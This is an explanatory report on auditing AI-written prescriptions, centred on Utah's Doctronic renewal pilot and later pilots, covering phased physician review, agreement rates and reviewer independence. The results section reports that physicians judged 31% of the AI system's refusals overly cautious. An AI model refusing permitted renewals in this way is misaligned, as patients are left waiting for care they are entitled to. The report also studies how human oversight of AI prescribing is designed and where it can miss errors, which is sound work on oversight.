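# Auditing AI-Written Prescriptions and Other AI Clinical Outputs

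## How AI-written prescriptions reach patients, and who checks them

An AI-written prescription is a prescription or renewal that an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposed or issued, whether or not a person approved it. Companies in Utah now use AI to renew prescriptions and to write new ones for acne. Hospitals across the United States use related software to write up consultations, draft messages to patients and suggest treatments.

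Auditing these outputs means checking them against the rules that apply to them. For a prescription, the rules come from federal drug law, state licensing law, the hospital's own policies and, in Utah, the terms under which the state allowed the AI system to operate. A policy violation is a prescription that breaks one of those rules, whether or not it harms the patient. If a hospital requires a kidney test within the past year before anyone renews a certain blood-pressure drug, a renewal without the test is a violation even when the patient's kidneys are healthy. Compliance officers, pharmacists, physicians and outside auditors each do some of this checking, at different times and with different information.

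### From request to dispensing

A patient with high blood pressure may learn that she has no refills left only when the pharmacy cannot refill the bottle (commentary in Drug Topics, 2026). She or the pharmacy then asks for a renewal. In an ordinary clinic, the request arrives in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds her chart, and joins a queue of messages that clinicians call the in-basket.

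According to *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a study of renewals of blood-pressure medication, a physician or staff member would ideally check three things before approving a renewal: the date of the last visit, whether laboratory monitoring is up to date, and whether earlier notes show that the drug is working. The typical request screen shows little of this information, and as in-baskets grow, physicians and staff are unlikely to look it up unless the software helps. An AI renewal system does much of this lookup for them.

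A hospital can connect the system to the patient's chart, but a company outside the hospital may have to work from less information. August AI, one of the companies in Utah's pilots, verifies the patient's identity, compares the request with data from Surescripts (a network that carries medication histories), and screens for drug interactions, gaps and suicidality, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). It is not settled whether this kind of information is enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) analyzes whether a renewal pilot should depend on access to the EHR of the patient's in-person provider. This matters to an auditor because a system cannot apply a rule about a laboratory result it never received.

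The system uses these data to recommend for or against renewal. If it recommends renewal, it fills in the drug, dose and quantity. It may also escalate the case, which means handing it to a clinician to decide. In Utah's refill pilots, the triggers for escalation include conflicting information, a clinical picture more complex than the agreed limits allow, and signs of a medication-related problem.

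According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician approves every refill, either by deciding on that particular case or through a protocol that physicians wrote in advance and the AI system follows. A physician's name on the prescription therefore does not prove that a physician read it. To confirm that one did, an auditor needs to check separately who opened the case and when.

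The prescription then goes to the pharmacy. A pharmacist checks it, dispenses the drug, and the patient takes it home.

### Advising, drafting and issuing

AI systems differ in how far they take a prescription before a person decides anything.

An advisory AI system shows the clinician a warning or a suggested treatment, and the clinician writes the order. If the clinician adopts the suggested drug and dose, the order counts as an AI-written prescription under the definition above, but it may look like any other order in the chart. An auditor can identify it only if the hospital kept the suggestion.

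An AI system that drafts prescriptions fills in the whole order, which a clinician then approves, changes or rejects. The draft becomes a prescription when the clinician signs it. A clinician may sign a draft unedited because they read it carefully and found it correct, or because they didn't read it at all. The same is true of AI-written clinical notes. *Trust, But Verify!*, UTHealth Houston's guide for compliance auditors, lists signing without modification among the things to look for in those notes.

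An AI system that issues prescriptions sends them to the pharmacy without a person deciding each case. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah became the first state to allow this for new prescriptions, with eight topical acne medicines from the company Nolla Health. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name.

The same software can move from drafting prescriptions to issuing them while it is in use. In Utah's pilots, physicians initially review each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Once the system meets agreed benchmarks and the state consents, it may send prescriptions directly. Two identically worded prescriptions sent a month apart may therefore have been checked quite differently, so an audit has to establish which arrangement applied on the day each was sent.

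### How widely hospitals use such systems

The best current figures come from a national survey that US hospitals answered between April and October 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed replies from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent hospitals nationwide. It found that 81% used AI of some kind and 77% used generative AI, which produces new text. The most common use, at 73%, was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and writes the note. Hospitals also used AI for clinical decision support (54%), generating messages to patients (42%) and recommending treatments (41%).

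The survey's 16 uses do not include drafting or issuing prescriptions, so these numbers do not measure how many hospitals have AI-written prescriptions or how many such prescriptions there are. The closest uses are treatment recommendation and decision support, which mainly involve systems that advise. The percentages are also shares of hospitals, so a hospital that uses a tool in one clinic counts the same as one that uses it everywhere.

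Adoption has still grown quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in 2024 and projected that about half would have it by the end of 2025. Because the study's title refers to AI integrated with the EHR, the fairer comparison for 2025 is probably the 61% of hospitals with EHR-integrated generative AI, not the headline 77%. On that comparison, the share nearly doubled in one year. A smaller poll by the market-research firm Eliciting Insights found that 75% of 120 health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 2026).

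Pharmacy departments seem to have adopted AI more slowly. In the 2024 survey of hospital pharmacy practice by the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), AI and predictive analytics had grown "slower than anticipated", according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Survey of Health-System Pharmacy Directors Has Mixed Message*. That survey predates most of the jump in generative AI, so the gap may have narrowed.

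AI that issues prescriptions remains rare by comparison, and the companies running it in Utah are not hospitals. This could change, as two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Who checks, and when

Pre-issue review takes place before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, so it can stop a bad prescription, but every patient has to wait for it. Retrospective review takes place after the AI system or the clinician has issued the prescription. It causes no delay, but the patient may already have taken the drug by the time the review finds a violation.

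Before issuing a prescription, the prescriber checks whether the drug and dose still suit the patient, given the last visit, the tests and the notes. Prescribers can delegate the lookup but are still responsible for the decision; the Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) states explicitly that clinicians remain responsible for every patient-care decision, regardless of what AI suggests. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) warn in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that human reviewers can miss AI mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence available to the person contradicts it.

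Pharmacists review prescriptions after they are issued and before the drugs are dispensed. This is too late to count as pre-issue review, but it can still keep a drug from the patient. Pharmacists check whether the drug fits the indication (the condition it is meant to treat), whether the dose is right and whether it interacts with other drugs, according to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a study from China. Chinese standards require this review for every prescription before dispensing, and *Performance of large language models in prescription review* reports a resulting workload of hundreds to thousands of prescriptions a day. In 2020, the *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings* found that 92.5% of American hospitals had a way for pharmacists to review medication orders on demand. The figure doesn't show how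 many orders were reviewed this way, and only 18.7% of the pharmacy directors responded.

A pharmacist outside the hospital may not have the patient's chart, and so may be unable to tell whether a required test was done. Utah addresses this by requiring each company to give pharmacists direct access to a licensed professional. Pharmacists may also escalate any AI-generated refill to one of the company's physicians. In the Nolla Health pilot, according to Holland & Knight, the prescription record also labels AI-initiated prescriptions so that pharmacies and regulators can identify them.

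The compliance officer checks whether the organisation followed the law and its own rules across all patients, rather than deciding about one patient as a prescriber does. In KHI's scheme, the chief compliance officer coordinates the AI policy, covers privacy law and vendors' obligations, and keeps the list of who performs each required control. The chief medical officer reviews the clinical sections, and the IT director maintains a register of approved AI tools. In a small hospital, one or two people may hold all these posts. Most of the compliance officer's checking of prescriptions happens after the fact, but the rules he or she writes determine what everyone earlier in the process looks for.

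Compliance staff cannot rely on complaints to find problems. Patients and their families have traditionally been among the first to detect harm, but Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families mostly cannot see the AI tools hospitals use, and that a report of an adverse event may not mention AI. To address this, Duke Health, where Economou works, includes an AI flag in its ordinary safety-reporting form. When somebody ticks it, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team, and the tool's named clinical and technical owners join the investigation. Joyce and colleagues write that such clear accountability for each tool is often missing elsewhere.

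The compliance officer checks whether prescriptions met the policy, and the internal auditor tests whether that review took place, covered what it was supposed to cover and would have found a violation. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, compares hospital oversight of AI with the "three lines of defense" in banking: front-line operations, risk management teams and internal auditors. The comparison somewhat overstates how closely hospitals follow that model. In ONC's 2024 figures, which cover predictive AI and not prescriptions, 74% of hospitals using it held more than one body accountable for evaluation. They named AI committees (66%), department leaders (60%), decision-support committees, senior executives and IT staff, but not internal audit. About 79% of these hospitals evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, so retrospective checking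 of AI is common, but it is unclear from these figures whether anyone independent reviews the results.

Outside regulators mostly see reports, not individual prescriptions. Utah's AI office approves each pilot's terms together with the state's licensing division, receives monthly reports, and must by law audit participants while an agreement is in force. Oversight is more limited elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has jurisdiction over software that counts as a medical device, and the Drug Enforcement Administration's rules govern prescriptions for controlled substances. Joyce and colleagues note that many documentation and administrative tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some outside any federal regulation. A hospital auditing an AI system's prescriptions should not assume that an agency has already examined the system.

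### The claim that no prescription violates policy

Suppose that a compliance officer tells the hospital's board that no AI-written prescription violated policy last month. This is a stronger statement than "we found no violations", which would be true if nobody had looked. To be entitled to it, staff need five conditions to hold together:

1. The policy gives an answer for every prescription, so that a person who knows the facts can say whether it complies.
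2. The record contains the facts on which that answer depends.
3. The review covers enough prescriptions to support a statement about all of them.
4. The reviewer, whether a person or a piece of software, catches the violations among the prescriptions reviewed.
5. The finding comes in time for somebody to act on it.

Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. A hospital that reviews every prescription still cannot detect a missed kidney test if the record does not show whether the test took place, and complete records help little if the reviewer clicks through them without reading them. Timing is somewhat different, because a late finding can still be accurate. But staff need the finding the same day if they want to assure a patient that today's prescription is safe to take.

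### An invented hospital group

A hypothetical hospital group has an AI system that writes 20,000 prescriptions a month. Twenty of them (0.1%) violate policy, and nobody at the group knows it.

Reviewing all 20,000 prescriptions each month would take more than six full-time staff. This assumes that a reviewer needs three minutes per prescription to open the chart, find the last visit and the relevant tests, and compare them with the policy. The total is 1,000 staff hours a month, at 160 working hours per person. The volume is about 670 prescriptions a day, which is within the range that Chinese hospital pharmacists face.

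The three minutes per prescription is an assumption, and the total time changes in proportion to it. The work would take about 333 hours at one minute each and about 3,333 hours at ten. The pace does not change what share of prescriptions contain violations. At three minutes each, a reviewer reads 20 prescriptions an hour and encounters a violation about once every 50 hours, or less than once in a 40-hour week.

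The group does not know the number is 20. Unless a patient, a pharmacist or a reviewer notices one of the violations, the group's figures for the month will be the same as if there had been none.

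## How Utah reviews prescriptions written by AI

Utah first allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions under a contract with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. The parties signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. Utah publishes such contracts, so outsiders can compare the checks the state required with the results the company reported.

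The contract is a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce certain rules for a limited time. Utah normally lets only licensed people authorize a renewal. The state's licensing division agreed to take no action when Doctronic's software authorizes one, as long as the company follows the agreement's terms.

### What the agreement permits

All three parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It lets Doctronic's AI system renew a prescription that a licensed provider has already written for a Utah resident, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement limits how many renewals a patient may have before seeing a clinician in person or by video, but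 it doesn't give a number. It bases the limit for each drug on the accepted standard of care, so an auditor would have to find out what limit Doctronic set.

The original drug list has 192 entries. Most are common treatments for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and a few are supplements, such as melatonin and vitamin E. The list leaves out controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum of May 2026, it also leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, which is hard to reconcile with the last exclusion because the same memorandum gives metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter.

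A patient first creates an account, proves her identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name is hers. It then looks up her medication history in Surescripts. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a provider licensed in Utah. Otherwise she answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it works, what else she takes, any side effects, allergies or new illnesses, and whether she has had the appropriate laboratory tests.

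The system may have only the patient's account of a laboratory test. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably hold test results, blood pressure readings or notes from a recent hospital stay. The memorandum recommended against requiring access to the patient's health record, partly because an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It proposed that Doctronic ask each patient either to share the record or to take a free video visit, and note the reason if the patient declines.

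The agreement doesn't specify how complex a case must be before the system escalates it. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists see a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated.

Every month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report must also include complaints, observations from the company's physicians, excerpts from a random sample of de-identified cases, and any adverse health outcomes the company becomes aware of. It does not have to include the number of renewals that broke a rule. The agreement rate is the closest substitute, but a physician and the system can agree on a renewal that violates policy.

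### Three phases of review

The agreement relaxes human review in three phases.

In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of all renewals each month. This phase also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. Doctronic also proposed an AI reviewer that reads every conversation.

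Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on a 10% sample, but under the agreement the company signed, sampling starts only in phase three. A 10% check in phase two would be a far weaker safeguard than the one in the agreement.

The state has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 filled prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The FAQ gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the signed text counts patients. The two counts can differ considerably because one patient may renew several drugs.

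Under the original rule, 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets could have ended phase one for every drug on the list, including blood thinners that no physician had yet reviewed. Counting by group prevents this. If the new groups follow the drug list's nine classes, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reached phase two, and rarely requested groups might stay in phase one for a long time.

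The agreement also sets no minimum for any of its phase one measures, which are the share of eligible requests the AI approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the rate at which prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. The office's FAQ says that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before review becomes lighter, so the office may hold Doctronic to a figure in practice, but the contract doesn't state one.

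### Results from the first five months

The state published results in May 2026. The title of TechTarget's article, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, summarizes them, and Fierce Healthcare gives the details.

The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information on the other 9%, which a second physician also reviewed. At least one physician approved 97% of the renewal recommendations. The system recommended against renewal in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and called the other 31% overly cautious.

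The published accounts don't give the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one, which originally ended at 250 patients, so the total may have been in the low hundreds. That is only a guess, because the change to 250 prescriptions per group allows phase one to run much longer. If there were 100 recommendations, three percent would be three renewals that neither physician approved, which is too few to draw conclusions about blood thinners or antidepressants.

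At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, and the first physician would agree with about 655 of them. It would decline 280, and physicians would agree with about 193. The system and the first physician would reach the same decision in about 848 cases, or 85%. This is lower than either headline figure because the system and the physicians disagreed more often about refusals than about renewals.

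Most of the disagreement over refusals is harmless in one sense, because patients escalated unnecessarily still get a physician's decision. Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, describe the overcaution as good. But Doctronic has a reason to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. A tuned system would approve some cases that the tested version sent to a physician. The agreement rates from the first five months would not apply to those cases, so an auditor would need results from after the change.

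Doctronic had little earlier evidence on renewals. Its proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data impressed the state's Department of Commerce. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should continue a drug she has taken for years.

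### Why rechecking only the disagreements raises the agreement rate

The figure rose from 91% to 97% because Doctronic sought a second opinion only on the cases the first physician questioned. Suppose the system recommends 100 renewals, and the first physician approves 91 and questions nine. If a second physician approves six of those nine, the reported figure becomes 97%, leaving three renewals that neither physician approved.

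Depending on how many of the nine the second physician approved, the figure could have ended anywhere from 91 to 100. It could not have fallen below 91, because nobody reviewed the 91 approved renewals a second time. Any of those that a second physician would have questioned still count as agreement.

We can estimate how many there might have been by assuming that the second physician is exactly as strict as the first and would question nine of the 100 renewals if shown all of them. Both physicians questioned three of those nine, so the other six must be among the 91 that the first physician approved.

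| Out of 100 recommended renewals | Second physician approves | Second physician questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| First physician questions | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Only the row for the nine questioned renewals reflects the published results. The split of the other 91 into 85 and six follows from the assumption. Under that assumption, one could accurately report for the same renewals that a single physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations, that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%, or that both agreed with 85%.

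Rechecking disagreements is a reasonable way to remove false flags, because physicians differ and a request for more information may show one physician's caution more than any fault in the recommendation. The state's data sheet notes that in most cases the second physician disagreed with the first one's request, and Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap to expected differences between reviewers. However, the second review does not find violations that the first physician missed, so the 97% is best read as an upper estimate.

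The state's review of risk also misses errors that the system and the physician share. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the service, Doctronic rated each disagreement between the system and its clinicians on a published scale of medical risk. The ratings ran from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Because Doctronic rated only disagreements, any renewal that both the system and the physician wrongly approved went unrated.

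A fairer test would also send a second physician a random selection of the approved renewals, without revealing which renewals the first physician had questioned. That would show how often two physicians disagree on ordinary cases, which is needed to interpret the 91%. According to the State of Utah's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This claim is plausible, since the physicians in the table above agree with each other on 88 of the 100 renewals. But the nine rechecked cases alone cannot establish it, because physicians were most likely to differ on those cases.

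The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now calls for companies to publish a quarterly report comparing the rate of disagreement between the AI and human reviewers with a measured rate of disagreement between humans. The report should also describe, in general terms, the cases in which a reviewer disagreed.

The physicians behind the 97% judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so even a perfect comparison would not show whether that information was complete. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the system had no record of it, both physicians could approve the renewal in good faith. Their agreement would show only that the system had made the decision they would make from the same information.

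### Who employs the reviewers

The physicians who produced these figures worked for Doctronic. The agreement requires them to hold a Utah licence but doesn't require them to be independent of the company.

This gives the company influence over its own results. Doctronic moves to lighter review only if its physicians agree with its system often enough, and lighter review saves it money on physicians' time. Even if the physicians are honest, the company can affect the agreement rate because it trains them in the programme, chooses what their screen shows and decides which cases get a second opinion. Its physicians may also come to share its view of what counts as an acceptable renewal.

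The reviewers were willing to object, questioning about one recommendation in eleven and overruling nearly a third of the refusals. But objecting to a refusal doesn't hurt the company, since it supports the case for approving more requests. Objections to approvals could hold Doctronic back, and only these went to a second physician.

Independent reviewers would remove the financial conflict, because the person deciding whether the system is ready would not depend on the company for a salary. They would still have to work from the facts the system collected, and they could still overlook an error when busy.

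### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, learned of the agreement only after the service had started. In a letter on 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked for the service to be suspended immediately. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It warned that patients who keep refilling without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

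The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They concluded that the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care" and saw no reason to stop it. They also told the board that such letters should come out of public meetings. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, said in a statement carried by News From The States that the company was taking part in the process as designed.

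In their reply, the officials addressed the risk to patients that week but said less about the later phases, in which a patient could take the drug before any physician had seen the renewal. They promised to start phase two only after phase one had shown consistent safety, and the evidence for that would come mainly from Doctronic's own reviewers.

The two sides disagree about what Doctronic should be compared with. The board described what a careful physician should do at each refill. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described what often happens in practice: a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they don't have, and pharmacists in most states may issue an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. Doctronic's process looks thorough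 by comparison. The memorandum also gives the main objection to this comparison. Emergency physicians can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, while missing test results matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews.

An auditor has to apply the rule in force at the time, whatever either comparison shows. The comparison with ordinary practice helps the state decide what that rule should be.

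The objections changed the pilot. The memorandum recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the state dropped it along with a headache medicine containing butalbital, leaving 190 entries on the drug list. The memorandum also proposed stricter handling of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. The system would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each refill, and any positive answer would send the case to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days, a physician visit would follow at about day 90, and current laboratory values would have to be on file before release. The FAQ's account of changes to the contract includes the two drug removals and the new phase-one threshold but not these protocols.

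Other physicians' groups sided with the board. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board's chair, urging the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes a wider medical debate over tasks that only doctors could previously do. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group on AI.

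### Who is accountable for a wrong renewal

Every renewal carries a physician's name, and the FAQ says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are unchanged. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber, relying on the AI, with no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The state has therefore largely given up its power to discipline the named prescriber for renewals in the later phases, though an injured patient can still sue.

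As of May, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. According to the FAQ, participating companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI.

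Courts have not yet worked out how to divide blame among the company, the named physician and the pharmacist, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case, says Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she considers most of the drugs in the pilot low-risk. She worries more that people who approve one use of AI will soon find they have allowed it a much larger role than they intended.

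Utah began with renewals of common drugs, added psychiatric renewals a few months later, and by October had approved new prescriptions. In its slides for the medical board, the state asks for help with about 40 further proposals. Pavelle has said that Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Each step may be justified on its own evidence, but the danger for an auditor is that evidence about one set of drugs is used as evidence about another.

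Federal regulators have so far left most of this oversight to the state. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language report based on the Associated Press, says that the FDA has authorized no AI chatbot and intends to take a restrained approach. Utah maintains that its agreements waive only state rules and do not affect the FDA's authority. In practice, apart from the companies' own checks, the main checks on these systems are the published terms and the state's monitoring.

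### Later pilots set stricter conditions

Legion Health, the second company to join, renews some psychiatric medicines. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives pass marks, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before the prescriptions are issued, and the system must reach more than 98% agreement with the physician. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. The system must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* adds that incidents can trigger further audits in the final phase.

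On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. One of them, Expect Fitness, plans pelvic-floor exercises and prescribes no drugs.

August AI renews existing prescriptions for maintenance drugs for adults whose condition is stable. As in the Doctronic pilot, it cannot start a drug or change a dose. Licensed prescribers at first review its refills before they are issued, and in later phases review them afterwards, according to Holland & Knight. The company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

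Nolla Health's system goes further than renewing prescriptions, because it chooses an acne treatment for a patient who may never have had one. The patient scans her face with an app and enters her medical history. The system scores the severity of her acne and picks from eight creams and gels. It is not allowed to prescribe pills, and fixed rules called hard stops block or escalate cases in which the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has acne that is too severe. The creams and gels carry less risk than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list, but Doctronic's renewals start from a diagnosis that a clinician has already made.

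HealthDay reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. After that, at least 10% must be checked each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

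| Company | What the AI may prescribe | Reviewed before issue | Reviewed after issue | Needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of 190 drugs | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% monthly | State approval; no agreement rate in the contract |
| Legion Health | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly random samples | Over 98%, then over 99% agreement |
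| August AI | Renewals of maintenance drugs for stable adults | Refills in the first phase | Refills in later phases | Written approval from regulators |
| Nolla Health | New prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, then at least 10% monthly | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Doctronic would meet Nolla's threshold with its 97% agreement rate but not with its first-reviewer rate of 91%. Both rates are below Legion's threshold. The comparison is rough because the drugs and tasks differ, but it shows why a contract needs to say how the company must calculate agreement as well as how high it must be.

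Nolla's two-physician rule is also stricter than Doctronic's second look. A Nolla prescription goes out only if both physicians approve it, whereas Doctronic's higher figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either does. With the invented numbers in the earlier table, Nolla's method passes 85 of 100 cases and Doctronic's passes 97. The requirement for no missed hard stops also helps because it doesn't depend on physicians' opinions. Being under 18 is a hard stop, for example, so a single prescription to a 17-year-old would count as a failure whatever the agreement rate.

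Nolla must report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure to the state within 24 hours. Automated prescribing then pauses, and the platform returns to full physician review. Any clinical disagreement during the final stage prompts an immediate review.

### The move to outside evaluators

When the Doctronic pilot began, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the AI office would rigorously evaluate the platform's safety and effectiveness. For the first months, the office's information on agreement came from the company. In March 2026, the *JAMA Health Forum* article *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards. TechRepublic reports that the article also pointed to thin evidence before launch, unresolved questions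 of accountability, and a need for independent evaluation and public reporting of results.

An outside security test found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the system's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

Utah has since started an independent evaluation of Doctronic, and the state's slides list third-party validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot. The evaluators could answer the questions that the company's figures leave open if they choose the cases themselves and include renewals that the first physician approved. If they only recalculate percentages from Doctronic's spreadsheet, they will check the arithmetic, but their results will still depend on how the cases in it were selected.

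Utah's October pilots include outside review (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Under the current rules, state-approved third-party evaluators will examine new proposals before launch. Once a care pathway pilot such as Nolla's is running, independent auditing firms and academic health organisations review de-identified records of the system's decisions and test its safeguards. Nolla met the medical board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews.

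These arrangements deal more directly than anything in the Doctronic contract with the problem of a company evaluating its own work. However, an evaluator who sees only the records of the system's decisions can test whether the system followed its rules but may have no way to check whether the patient's answers were true.

### Whether Doctronic has reached phase two

Doctronic's 12-month term ran to 24 October 2026. The original contract allowed one extension of up to 12 months, which the company had to request at least 30 days before the term ended. According to its current FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may grant up to two extensions. The FAQ also states that the office must decide whether the programme continues past October, but it records no decision. HealthDay reported on 4 November that the state kept the programme after the board's protest, but didn't mention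 an extension. If the office granted no extension, the state's relief has lapsed and Doctronic's software can no longer authorize renewals.

There is also no public sign that phase two began. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare, and the FAQ lists what a medication group must do to advance but doesn't name any group that has. The company's quarterly public reports should give the date of any move to phase two and the results that justified it. The published agreement rates all come from phase one, when a physician had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. If Doctronic's agreement with Utah ended in October, the company must give the state a final report by 23 November, including any harm to patients.

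## Which prescribing policies a computer can check

A computer can easily check whether a renewal exceeds 90 days. It can check whether the patient's kidney test is recent enough only if it can find the test, and it can't check whether a renewal is "clinically appropriate" until somebody defines the phrase. Most prescribing policies mix rules like these, so before a hospital uses software to look for violations, it has to work out which rules the software can apply.

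### Violations, poor choices and harm

A prescription can violate a policy, be a poor clinical choice, and harm the patient, but each of these can be true without the other two.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. If the AI system renews a blood-pressure tablet for 45 days so that it runs out on the same day as the patient's other medicines, the renewal violates the policy, even though the choice is sensible and the patient is fine.

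Suppose an AI system renews diphenhydramine, an antihistamine that some people take for sleep, for a woman of 80. Specialists in the care of older people advise against this because the drug can cause confusion and falls. The renewal is a poor choice even if the hospital has no rule about age and the drug does her no harm.

Harm can also follow a good decision. A man who has taken lisinopril for years gets a renewal that meets every rule and that any physician would have approved. A week later his face and throat swell, a rare reaction to the drug that can appear after years of treatment.

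A hospital that counted only injuries would find just the third case, where nobody did anything wrong. A rule check would find only the 45-day renewal. To find the diphenhydramine renewal, the hospital needs either a clinician to read it or a new rule about age.

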